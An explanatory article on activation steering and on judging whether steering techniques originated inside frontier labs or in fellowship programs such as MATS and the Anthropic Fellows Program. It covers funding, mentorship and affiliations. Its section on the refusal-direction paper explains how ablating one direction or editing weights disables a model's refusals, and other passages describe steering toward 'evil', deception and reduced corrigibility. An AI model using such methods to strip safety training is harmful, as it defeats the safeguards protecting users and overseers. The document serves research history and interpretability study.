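# Judging whether a steering technique came from inside or outside a frontier lab when fellowship programs produced the paper

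## Steering, fellowship programs and the question of origin

*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, lists three affiliations for its first author, Christina Lu: MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Oxford. MATS is an independent research fellowship. Anthropic, like Google DeepMind and OpenAI, is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Its Fellows Program funds and supervises researchers it does not employ. The paper is about steering, which means changing a language model's output by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without retraining it. The author list alone is not enough to determine whether this steering technique came from inside or outside a frontier lab.

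Of the other four names, Jack Gallagher, Kyle Fish and Jack Lindsey are listed with Anthropic and Jonathan Michala with MATS, so they do not settle the question either. DeepLearning.AI's article *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones* credited Lu and colleagues at MATS, Oxford and Anthropic, in that order, while PPC Land's *AI psychosis warning* credited "Anthropic and affiliated institutions". Both are defensible readings of the title page. Several of the best-known steering papers have a similar background and present the same difficulty.

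### How steering works

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner and colleagues, 2023) uses the common name for this running total, the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the stream's final state. Qwen 3 32B, one of the models that Lu and colleagues studied, has 64 layers, and Llama 3.3 70B has 80.

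An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at a given layer while processing a given piece of text. A list of *n* numbers is also a vector, a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and this makes steering possible. If texts that show some quality tend to produce activations in one region of the space, and texts that lack it tend to produce activations in another, then a direction leads from the second region to the first. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea to Word2vec, an early system that assigned vectors to words. In that system, the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen". It remains a working hypothesis that large language models store many concepts as directions. Lu and colleagues concede that their version of the hypothesis, which represents a model's default character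 as a single straight line, is probably flawed.

A steering vector is a direction of this kind that a researcher adds to the activations, or subtracts from them, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Turner and colleagues obtained theirs from a single pair of prompts, for instance one about love and one about hate, by subtracting the activation for the second from the activation for the first. One pair is a thin basis, since any two prompts differ in many ways besides the one of interest. Averaging over many examples removes much of the accident, and the resulting method, difference in means, is in wide use, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes. The researcher collects one set of texts that show the behaviour and another set that do not, records the activation for each at a chosen layer, and computes

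*v* = (mean activation on texts with the behaviour) − (mean activation on texts without it).

The second step is an addition. While the model is writing, the researcher intervenes at the chosen layer and replaces the activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

or in words: new activation = old activation + strength × vector. The remaining layers then work on *h*′ as though the model had produced it unaided. The model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, stay as they were, and setting the strength *α* to zero restores the original behaviour.

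Suppose that activations had only two dimensions and that the behaviour was flattery. Two flattering replies give the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), whose mean is (5, 2). Two plain replies give (1, 2) and (3, 4), with a mean of (2, 3). The difference in means is

*v* = (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1).

Now the model begins a new reply, and its activation at that layer is (2, 2). A strength of 0.5 changes the activation to (2, 2) + 0.5 × (3, −1) = (3.5, 1.5), which is closer to the flattering examples. A strength of −0.5 changes it to (0.5, 2.5), which is further from them. A strength of 2 changes it to (8, 0), which is beyond anything in either set of examples. There is little reason to expect sensible text from an activation so unlike those the model normally computes.

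Real models behave roughly this way, with thousands of dimensions instead of two. Lambert describes a model steered along a direction for "evil": at a strength of 0.5 its advice becomes slightly less ethical, at 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. These figures do not carry over directly to other models because the typical size of an activation varies, so Lu and colleagues scaled their vectors against the average size at the relevant layer. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a vector's effect also varies within one model, depending on the activation it is added to and on what the later layers do with the result. Lambert also reports that retraining a model on suitable examples shapes its character better than steering does.

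Researchers have varied both how the direction is found and how it is applied. Feature steering takes the direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into interpretable parts, so no one has to assemble contrasting examples. Lu and colleagues still found their direction by contrasting mean activations, but they adjusted an activation only when it fell below a set level along that direction.

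All of these methods require the researcher to read and change a model's activations. A company's public interface normally doesn't allow this, because it only takes in and returns text. Open-weight models do allow it, because their developers have published the parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines the category by the freedom to download and adapt those parameters. Lu and colleagues said they chose three open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, because they needed access to model internals. They also noted that none of the three is a frontier model. Someone with no connection to Anthropic could therefore have downloaded the same models and run the same procedure, given enough computing power. This weakens the argument that the technique came from inside a lab because only a lab had the necessary model, but it doesn't show who had the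 idea.

### The two programs

MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, is run by a charity of the same name. It places early-career researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months. It now calls its participants fellows rather than scholars. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021 and produced more than 220 research papers. The same page lists "activation/representation engineering", the broader field to which steering belongs, among the research agendas that MATS fellows have helped to develop. This is MATS's account of its own record, on a page meant to attract applicants, and "helped develop" leaves room for other contributors.

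The Anthropic Fellows Program is younger and belongs to the lab. Anthropic launched it as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, with the first cohort due to start in March 2025, and told applicants that they would "not be officially employed by Anthropic". The aim was for each fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. Anthropic now says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Fellows work for four months on questions that fit the company's research priorities, choosing among projects that Anthropic staff propose. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, they will primarily use external infrastructure, such as open-source models and public interfaces.

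MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program overlap. MATS has an "Anthropic Stream", in which Anthropic employees propose projects to MATS fellows and supervise them. MATS's *Anthropic* page lists Jack Lindsey and Kyle Fish among its mentors, and both co-wrote *The Assistant Axis*. According to the paper's acknowledgements, the research took place under both programs, so its MATS affiliation does not show that the work was independent of the lab.

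### Why anyone disputes it

The origin of a steering technique matters because it bears on a larger disagreement about whether a safety-focused organization needs to build frontier models. Anthropic, which presents itself as such an organization, builds some of the most capable AI models in the world. Its 2023 justification, as quoted in the LessWrong analysis *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, is that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems", and that this takes an institution able to work with large models. Critics answer that most useful safety work needs no such models and that building them adds to the danger. Building them looks more productive if the useful techniques come from people inside the labs, but may be unnecessary for a safety-focused organization if outsiders invent those techniques using open-weight models. Anthropic does not claim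 a monopoly on safety research, and its *Core views on AI safety* calls for a wide range of public and private actors to support it.

The LessWrong analysis tried to test the disagreement on 477 safety papers and blog posts. A language model, following a written rubric, judged that only 13 of them, or 2.7%, needed frontier capabilities or access for their central result. Among the papers on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, 86.5% fell into the two categories that need no frontier model. These figures are useful evidence about which models the research required, but much weaker evidence about where the ideas came from, because a paper can use only open-weight models and still get its central idea from a lab employee who otherwise works on frontier ones.

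The classifications begin to conflict once they take people into account. The same analysis treats a paper as affiliated with a frontier lab if at least one of the organizations behind it is a frontier lab, so *The Assistant Axis* counts as a lab paper. A 2026 forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, instead lists "most MATS projects" among external groups that develop techniques for export to the labs, so a paper written under MATS would usually count as outside work. The two authors may agree on all the facts, but they drew the boundary in different places for different purposes. A total taken from either source could be used to support either side of the argument about building frontier models.

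### Five questions about origin

A technique's origin is where its idea, method and first demonstration came from, regardless of who later adopted it. For papers from fellowship programs, these often come from different places. Five questions help identify the origin: who did the work, what was new in it, who supplied the idea and the supervision, who paid, and what would have happened otherwise.

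Printed affiliations are limited evidence of who did the work, because they show only what one version of a paper listed, and people change jobs. Nina Panickssery's well-known steering paper came out of her 2023 MATS fellowship, and she then joined Anthropic as a research scientist. Looking up her current employer would therefore not show where she was when she did the research. Program records have gaps as well. MATS's page for the paper by Lu and colleagues names only Lu as a MATS fellow, though the paper also lists MATS as an affiliation for Michala.

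Steering papers build closely on one another, so it is fair to credit each paper only with what it added and to trace the inherited parts to their own origins. Lu and colleagues computed their directions with methods similar to those of an earlier paper on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, computed from written descriptions of the traits. They describe their work as an extension of that framework and their intervention as an adaptation of prior steering research, including that of Turner and colleagues. Crediting the whole procedure to whoever wrote the latest paper would move a good deal of older work from inside to outside, or the reverse.

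The source of the idea is harder to see from outside. In the Anthropic Stream at MATS, staff first pitch projects, fellows spend about a week trying some of them out, and whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. A fellow may therefore run every experiment on a question that a lab employee posed. But fellows may also propose their own projects, so the general procedure does not show how any particular paper began. *The Assistant Axis* thanks Cem Anil for early mentorship and lists Lindsey and Lu as corresponding authors. These details suggest substantial guidance but do not show who first thought of looking for the axis.

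Payment is easier to trace, through stipends and computing budgets, but it is weaker evidence of where an idea came from. A funder can make a project possible without contributing any ideas, as charitable foundations routinely do. Lab money is evidence of a lab's part in the origin mainly when the lab also chose the topic, provided a supervisor or contributed in some similar way.

The argument about frontier models depends on the last question, what would have happened without the lab's involvement, which cannot be answered from an author list or acknowledgements. Lab staff may have supervised a project that an independent group would have completed a few months later, in which case they contributed but made little difference to whether the technique exists. Or a mentor familiar with unreleased models may have suggested a problem that nobody outside the lab had noticed. The best available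 evidence is indirect. It comes from checking whether the method needed anything that only the lab had, and whether other researchers reached the same result without it.

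## What the programs supply: money, compute, ideas and supervision

Anthropic and MATS each give fellows money for living costs, computing power, an experienced supervisor, and either a research question or help finding one. Both have changed their terms repeatedly, so the terms that applied during a paper's research matter more than those on the program's current web page.

### Money

Anthropic launched its Fellows Program in December 2024, according to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026). The pilot offered fellows six months of full-time research, a stipend of $2,100 a week and access to benefits. Anthropic also provided a pooled research budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing, human data (answers and ratings that researchers pay people to provide) and other research costs.

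For the current four-month program, Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month for computing power ("compute"). The stipend reached $3,850 a week for the May and July 2026 cohorts. For January 2027, Anthropic advertises $4,615 a week in its economics and policy workstream. The table compares these terms with those of recent MATS cohorts. The last column adds each fellow's stipend and budget, counting four months as 17 weeks and six months as 26.

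| Program and cohort | Length | Stipend | Research or compute budget | Total per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, 2025 pilot | 6 months | $2,100 a week | about $10,000 a month | about $115,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | about $15,000 a month | about $125,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows, January 2027 | 4 months | $4,615 a week | about $15,000 a month | about $138,000 |
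| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in all | $12,000 in all | $27,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 12 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month | about $39,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical tracks | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | up to $16,000 a month | up to about $67,000 |

An Anthropic fellow in mid-2026 receives about $125,000 in stipend and compute: $65,450 in stipend (17 weeks at $3,850) and $60,000 in compute (four months at $15,000). The pilot cost nearly as much per fellow but lasted six months, so monthly spending per fellow has risen from about $19,000 to about $31,000. These figures exclude benefits, office space, recruitment and the mentor's time. The MATS totals also exclude the housing, meals and travel that MATS covers. In the forum thread *What would your organisation do with extra funding*, Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 while he was raising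 money for the 2026 programs.

MATS, a charity, now offers technical fellows a slightly larger monthly compute budget than Anthropic does, so a charity can evidently afford this much. The cash donations listed on MATS's *Financial Transparency* page for 2025 total about $20.9 million, and about 96% of that came from two philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving and the Good Ventures Foundation. No frontier lab appears among the cash donors, although $50,000 came through Schwab Charitable, which passes on money for donors whom MATS does not name.

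Labs have given MATS credits and subscriptions instead. Anthropic gave API credits worth an estimated $35,000 in late 2024, Google gave a $100,000 academic award for its Gemini models in November 2025, and OpenAI gave $120,000 worth of access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding tool Codex in March 2026. Thinking Machines, another AI developer, gave research grants for which MATS lists no dollar value. The three gifts with listed values total $255,000, a little over 1% of the cash that MATS received in 2025 alone. Donations therefore account for little of any influence labs have over MATS research.

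These accounts begin in 2024, when MATS became independent of its fiscal sponsor, the charity Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, so they don't cover the 2023 cohort in which Panickssery did her steering research. Even after 2024, the money did not always come from MATS. According to an older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for applicants to the winter 2026 cohort, a different organization, AI Safety Support, would pay fellows a stipend of $14,400. Fellows who wanted to stay on after the main program had to find their own funding for living costs, office space and compute. MATS now arranges all of that, with a stipend of $7,680 a month during the extension. A third party that neither MATS nor the mentor's employer controls may therefore have funded an older paper that a fellow finished during an extension.

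### What "lab compute" can mean

People use "lab compute" for at least three different things, and for a steering paper the differences are large.

One source of compute is the lab's own cluster, where the company trains and runs its models. Someone with full access to it could record and change the activations of a model that the company has never released. Outsiders could not repeat or check such an experiment without the company's help. If a steering technique required such access, the lab's part in its origin would be hard to dispute.

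The lab may also pay for outside compute. A fellow rents processors from a cloud provider, downloads an open-weight model and sends Anthropic the bill, or draws on a budget that Anthropic has set up. Here the lab contributes money. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the three models that Lu and colleagues studied, has about 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 140 gigabytes, which fits on two 80-gigabyte processors. If such a processor rents for $3 an hour, $15,000 buys 5,000 hours, enough to run roughly seven of them day and night for a month. That budget easily covers finding and testing steering vectors on a model of this size, work that a MATS fellow on a technical track and many university groups could also afford.

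API credits are the remaining kind. An API (application programming interface) that is open to the public normally exchanges only text and gives no access to activations. The credits are literally lab compute, since the computation runs on machines the company controls, but they can't pay for the central step of a steering experiment, which requires that access. They can pay for the work around it, such as having a strong model write test questions or grade the steered replies. Anthropic's gift of credits to MATS could have helped a steering project with such work, but with little else.

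Anthropic's safety fellows have mostly worked with the second and third kinds. For the pilot, Anthropic wrote that all projects would use publicly available APIs and open-source models. Its posting for the 2026 cohorts loosened this to "primarily use external infrastructure", which allows exceptions. The experiments in a first-cohort paper were therefore presumably not run on Anthropic's cluster. This is less certain for later cohorts, where a paper's description of its models and hardware is better evidence than the program's terms.

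MATS papers need the same check, because a mentor can bring resources that don't pass through MATS's accounts. Dan Valentine, a former MATS fellow who now works at Anthropic, recalls in a MATS testimonial that his mentor Ethan got the team access to more models and a large compute budget. He doesn't say who provided them. His account shows that a MATS fellow's resources can exceed the standard package, and a mentor who works at a lab is an obvious route for any of the three kinds of lab compute.

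### Ideas and supervision

Anthropic's fellows choose from projects that staff pitch to them and, as Anthropic describes it, "shape" the chosen project in close collaboration with their mentors. Under the launch terms, mentors would similarly provide ideas for potential projects, along with weekly research meetings and discussion over Slack. A pitch can be a single sentence about a puzzling behaviour, in which case most of the method would be the fellow's, or a plan with the experiments already laid out, in which case most of it would be the mentor's. The two resulting papers could have identical author lists. Without other evidence, it is reasonable to assume that the topic came from the lab and that fellow and mentor worked out the method together.

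MATS gives its mentors a different sort of influence, starting with the choice of fellows. Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy, and then apply to streams within them. A stream is a group of related projects under one or more mentors who share a research agenda. According to MATS, mentors rank the applicants they would like to work with, applicants rank the streams, and a matching process uses both rankings to decide offers. By the time a fellow arrives, the mentor has set the general direction of the work.

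MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that most fellows define an independent project with their mentor in the early weeks after they start. They submit a proposal or research plan partway through and present a poster at the end. Under the older arrangement, applicants could also apply with their own research proposals, although MATS warned that this route was likely to be more selective. A MATS fellow is therefore somewhat more likely than an Anthropic fellow to have come up with their own project, but this difference nearly disappears in the Anthropic Stream at MATS.

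Current MATS fellows can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus more frequent messages, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. At that minimum, a mentor spends 12 hours in meetings over a program in which the fellow works 480. The fellow clearly does most of the work, but hours are a poor measure of who originated a technique. A mentor may supply the paper's central idea in ten minutes by explaining that a certain contrast between activations is worth measuring. MATS also assigns each fellow a research manager, who meets most fellows weekly, comments on research plans and helps when a project stalls. This supervision comes from outside any lab, and an author list is unlikely to reveal it.

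Fellows become more independent over time. About three quarters continue into the extension, which depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their earlier work. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of the total time its fellows spend in the program, and expects them to be highly autonomous by then. A technique that a fellow developed eight months in may owe much less to the mentor's original agenda than one from the first twelve weeks.

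The mentor's employer also varies. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. Earlier cohorts had mentors from the UK's AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and the think tank RAND. So the mentor's name is much more informative about whether lab staff supervised a paper than the MATS name, which is no evidence either way.

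### Publication and hiring rates

Anthropic now reports that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company. It gave higher figures in its posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, stating that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received full-time offers.

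The higher figures appear to describe a single early cohort. A later version of the posting, reproduced by the University of Chicago, attributes the 80% to "one of our earlier cohorts", and Rumage attributes it to the first. An earlier edition of Anthropic's program page gives the 40% as the share of the first cohort who joined. If that cohort had the planned 10 to 15 members, 40% is four to six people, and one more or one fewer hire would have changed the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The newer figures cover a much larger group, so they are the better guide to the program as a whole.

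The figures don't show that the program has become less productive. Producing a paper is easier than publishing one, and some of the 200 fellows may have finished too recently to have published anything. Offers and hires also differ, since people decline offers. Rumage reports that between 25% and 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer, which fits either of Anthropic's figures.

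A hiring rate above a third makes the fellowship partly a recruitment channel, and Anthropic is open about this. Its posting for the 2026 cohorts suggests that good candidates "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". Fellows who hope for a job have some reason to choose the project a prospective manager likes best, which would pull their topics toward the lab's priorities even where they are formally free to choose. This effect is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it.

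MATS publishes no comparable figure for hiring by labs. It reports that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security, down from the roughly 80% it reported in January 2026. That share includes those at frontier labs, government institutes, nonprofits and universities. About 10% of alumni have co-founded organizations in the field, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a survey of early cohorts, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, which critics of the labs would count against the program. Two of them described jobs at Anthropic that involved pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Former MATS team members now manage Anthropic's external partnerships in AI safety, according to Kidd.

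The programs' publication totals also overlap. Anthropic credits its fellows Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian with a 2025 project in which AI agents found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in blockchain contracts. MATS lists the same project among its research and names Xiao as its fellow. The same list includes the activation-engineering paper by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues. Both programs may be right about Xiao, since a person can hold both fellowships. But anyone who added MATS's 220 papers to Anthropic's would count some of them twice, as both a charity's work and a lab's.

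### Employment, ownership and the word "fellow"

Employment is the best-documented part of a fellow's legal position. Anthropic did not employ its pilot fellows. In more recent postings, it distinguishes the program from its full-time roles, and the rules for those roles on education, visas and office attendance do not apply to fellows. MATS describes its stipends as private grants from a nonprofit to individuals for independent research. On these terms, neither a MATS fellow nor an Anthropic safety fellow is lab staff, even when a lab employee supervises the work and the lab pays for it.

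Neither Anthropic's program announcements nor MATS's guidance for applicants includes a rule about who owns the intellectual property, whether a lab may review a paper before publication, or which affiliation a fellow should list. The agreements that fellows sign may include such rules. The lack of public rules matters most for affiliations, because if authors follow no common rule, two fellows in the same position may list different institutions, one the program and the other a university. Anthropic wants fellows to produce public output, so it is unlikely to use any review to keep most results secret, but a lab could still use one to remove details or delay a paper.

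OpenAI's equivalent program separates fellows from the lab more clearly. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, announced in April (OpenAI, 2026), is for external researchers and runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, compute support, mentorship from OpenAI staff, and API credits "and other resources as appropriate", but no access to internal systems. OpenAI expects a paper, benchmark or dataset at the end. A fellow who wanted to study steering would need an open-weight model and processors to run it on, because API credits would not be enough. The program's Berkeley workspace belongs to Constellation, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. Constellation also handles applications for Anthropic's program and runs the Berkeley workspace for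 Anthropic's fellows. Fellows of the two competing labs can therefore work in the same building, and an idea could easily pass between them without leaving any trace in a paper.

Anthropic also uses "fellow" for people much closer to its staff. Its STEM Fellows, scientists and engineers who help improve Claude's scientific reasoning, worked at its San Francisco office during a pilot from June to September 2026. Anthropic offered them a stipend of about $3,800 a week and access to its frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tools. Business Today reports that the pilot's datasets and tests already inform Claude's training, and that fellows in the next round, from January to May 2027, will have four-month fixed-term contracts at the company's headquarters, paying $100,000 to $167,000 for the period. A safety fellow on the 2026 stipend received about $65,000 for four months. If a STEM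 fellow devised a steering method under such a contract, most people would reasonably call it inside work.

At the other extreme, a Claude Corps fellow may do no AI research at all. Anthropic funds and manages Claude Corps, according to Anthropic's *Program overview*, but CodePath employs the fellows, who spend twelve months helping nonprofits use Claude. The author's note "Anthropic fellow" could in principle refer to any of these arrangements. The program and year determine whether the author was an outsider with a grant or something close to a temporary employee.

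## Reading an author list when authors change employer

Printed affiliations go out of date easily in machine learning. Authors usually post a preprint, revise it over a year or more and present it at a conference, and any of them may change jobs meanwhile. Three of the best-known steering papers, from 2023 and 2024, list Anthropic employees in their latest versions. In each case, at least one of those employees did some or all of the work before joining Anthropic.

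### Activation Addition

In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that was far behind the frontier by 2023. They computed each vector from a single pair of prompts, padding the shorter one with spaces to match the longer one's token count. They multiplied the vector by a coefficient, typically between 3 and 15, and added it to the activations for a new prompt, starting at the first token. The method needs no training or labelled data, but it does need a prompt pair, layer and coefficient that work, which Turner and colleagues found by trial and error.

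In their main demonstration, they made a steering vector by contrasting the prompt "weddings" with an empty one, then had the model continue the sentence "I went up to my friend and said". They generated 200 continuations for each layer at which they added the vector. Steering worked best at the sixth layer, where more than 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. The test is easy to pass because a single word such as "bride" counts as a success, even if the rest of the text is nonsense.

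A second test is more informative because it also measured side effects. On a large collection of web pages, the vector reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, by about 12% on pages about weddings and by less than 1% on other pages. Putting the word "weddings" at the start of each sentence reduced perplexity by 11% on the wedding pages but raised it by 13% on the others. Steering was therefore more selective than prompting, at least for this topic and this model. Not every vector worked, however. One made from "Love" alone left the model as abusive as before, although one made from "Love" and "Hate" had turned an abusive continuation into an affectionate one.

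The experiment ran on a desktop computer with one Nvidia RTX A5000, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It did not require a frontier lab's models or computing power.

None of the six authors listed a frontier lab in that version, from August 2023. Alexander Turner, Lisa Thiergart and Ulisse Mini listed SERI MATS, the program's name at the time. Gavin Leech listed the University of Bristol and Arb Research, and David Udell and Monte MacDiarmid called themselves independent scholars. Even here, the affiliations don't reliably show who was a fellow. On its page for the paper, MATS names Thiergart, Udell and Mini as alumni, though Udell had not listed the program. Turner, who was not an alumnus, presumably listed it because he was a mentor.

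The October 2024 version has a new title, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, a seventh author, Juan Vazquez, and new experiments on more recent models. It also lists one author, MacDiarmid, at Anthropic. According to the contribution statement, he wrote most of the shared library code used to run the experiments. A reader who saw only this version could reasonably conclude that an Anthropic engineer had built the tools for the best-known early steering paper.

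The earlier version makes that very unlikely. It links to a complete code repository, under a GitHub account called "montemac", when MacDiarmid was describing himself as independent. It also lists the software used in the experiments, including version 2.0.1 of the data-analysis package pandas, which was released in April 2023, so at least some of the runs took place between April and August of that year. This evidence doesn't directly show where MacDiarmid worked in January or February, and he may have had another job he didn't list. But it is hard to see why someone already employed by Anthropic would have called himself an independent scholar in August. He probably wrote the original code outside the lab and joined Anthropic afterwards. He may have helped with the later experiments while working there, but the technique already existed by then.

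### Contrastive Activation Addition

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reported that Activation Addition did not work consistently for different behaviours, and they replaced the one pair with hundreds. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The vector is the difference between the mean activations at the two sets of letters. Since both prompts share the question, most of its effect cancels. If the matching answer is A about as often as B, the effect of the letter cancels too.

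Rimsky and colleagues added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. They worked mainly with the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta that had already had safety training. Llama 2 Chat was a harder and more relevant target than GPT-2-XL, which only continues text.

The results varied a good deal by behaviour. In the 2024 version of the paper, the score is the average probability that the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 questions not used to make the vector. Adding the vector for corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or change the model, raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding the vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was meant to raise the score but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60. The 7-billion-parameter model showed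 the same pattern, with corrigibility rising from 0.64 to 0.91 and sycophancy falling from 0.69 to 0.62.

Subtracting the sycophancy vector from the smaller model did reduce the score further, to 0.54. In the December 2023 version, where the model wrote free answers instead of choosing a letter, adding the vector to a model already retrained to be sycophantic increased the share of sycophantic replies by another 19%. The method clearly changes behaviour, but the multiple-choice results don't support the claim that any behaviour can be turned up or down at will.

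Computing a vector took about five minutes on one Nvidia L40 processor, which the group rented through a public marketplace. The 2024 version covers seven behaviours, so all the vectors needed about 35 minutes, which would cost a little over a dollar at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Almost anyone could afford to compute the vectors, though the full project cost more because it also included retraining models for comparison, generating questions and grading answers.

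Anthropic's part was larger here than in Activation Addition. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, mentored the project and is one of the paper's authors. Many of the questions came from Anthropic's "Advanced AI Risk" dataset, which Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers had described in a 2022 paper. Anthropic's Claude 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 helped write further questions, and Claude 2 graded most of the free answers in the first version. These materials were useful but replaceable, since Anthropic had already published the dataset and the 2024 version used GPT-4 as the grader. Hubinger's supervision is harder to assess, because the data and code don't show how much of the design came from him.

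The affiliations in the author list changed between versions, making Anthropic look more prominent in the later one. In December 2023, two of the six authors, Hubinger and Meg Tong, listed Anthropic. Nina Rimsky listed MATS, and Nick Gabrieli and Julian Schulz listed MATS alongside their universities. Turner, who had listed SERI MATS four months earlier, listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. In the 2024 version, three of the six authors are at Anthropic, because Rimsky, now Nina Panickssery, had joined the company.

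On its page for the paper by Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, MATS lists four of the six authors as its fellows: Gabrieli, Panickssery, Schulz and Tong. Two of the three Anthropic authors in the 2024 version are therefore also MATS fellows, and Hubinger is the only one who isn't. Both "half from Anthropic" and "two-thirds from MATS" would accurately describe the author list.

The first version is consistent with Panickssery moving from MATS to Anthropic after the research, but it doesn't settle Tong's case because it already lists her at Anthropic. She may have done her share as a fellow and changed jobs before the preprint appeared, or she may have joined the project as an employee after an earlier fellowship. The MATS page gives no dates for her. It would be wrong to classify her work as inside or outside the lab without better evidence, such as a dated career history or a statement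 from her.

### The refusal direction

The third paper is about refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. This gave a candidate direction for each layer and token position they examined, and they kept the one that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

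They could then induce refusal by adding the direction, as in ordinary steering. To prevent it, they used a different operation called ablation, which removes from an activation whatever part of it lies along the direction. If *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, and *h* is the activation, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*)*r*.

The product *r* · *h* measures how far the activation extends along *r*, and the formula subtracts that amount. In the earlier flattery example, the activation is (2, 2) and the direction is (3, −1). The part of (2, 2) that lies along (3, −1) is (1.2, −0.4), and removing it leaves (0.8, 2.4), which is at right angles to the direction. Unlike adding a fixed vector, ablation doesn't require choosing a strength, because the formula adjusts to each activation.

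Arditi and colleagues applied this at every layer and token position in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, erasing one direction largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, while adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. They also showed how to alter a model's parameters permanently so that no layer can write to the direction. This gives the same result without intervening while the model runs, though it is not steering in the strict sense. Anyone with the model's parameters can therefore disable its refusals with little compute.

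Later researchers have qualified the word "single". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. It finds a distinct direction for each, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes a 2025 result by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal. The original method can still switch refusal on or off, but it probably doesn't isolate everything a model uses to decide whether to refuse.

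The printed affiliations in the refusal paper are particularly misleading. It lists Andy Arditi as "Independent", Oscar Obeso and Daniel Paleka at ETH Zürich, Aaquib Syed at the University of Maryland, Wes Gurnee at MIT, and Panickssery, under her earlier surname, at Anthropic. It gives no affiliation for Neel Nanda. MATS doesn't appear in the list, so a search of affiliations for MATS papers would miss this one.

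Yet MATS was central to the project. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had described the work earlier in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, posted on the Alignment Forum on 27 April. They wrote that it came from Nanda's stream in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, with Gurnee as co-supervisor. That post has five authors. Panickssery and Paleka are only thanked, for conversations and review, but both are co-authors on the preprint that Arditi and colleagues submitted on 17 June. An Anthropic employee thus joined the author list in the two months after the group announced its main result.

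This doesn't mean Panickssery contributed little. According to the paper's contribution statement, she first proposed trying to extract a linear refusal direction, and she advised an initial project on refusal in Llama 2. Arditi discovered that ablating one direction disables refusal and devised the permanent version. Obeso ran early experiments that used activation addition to bypass refusals, Gurnee advised on methods, and Nanda was the primary supervisor. Arditi and Obeso had begun the project with Panickssery as their mentor in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a part-time program. Arditi and Syed continued it at MATS.

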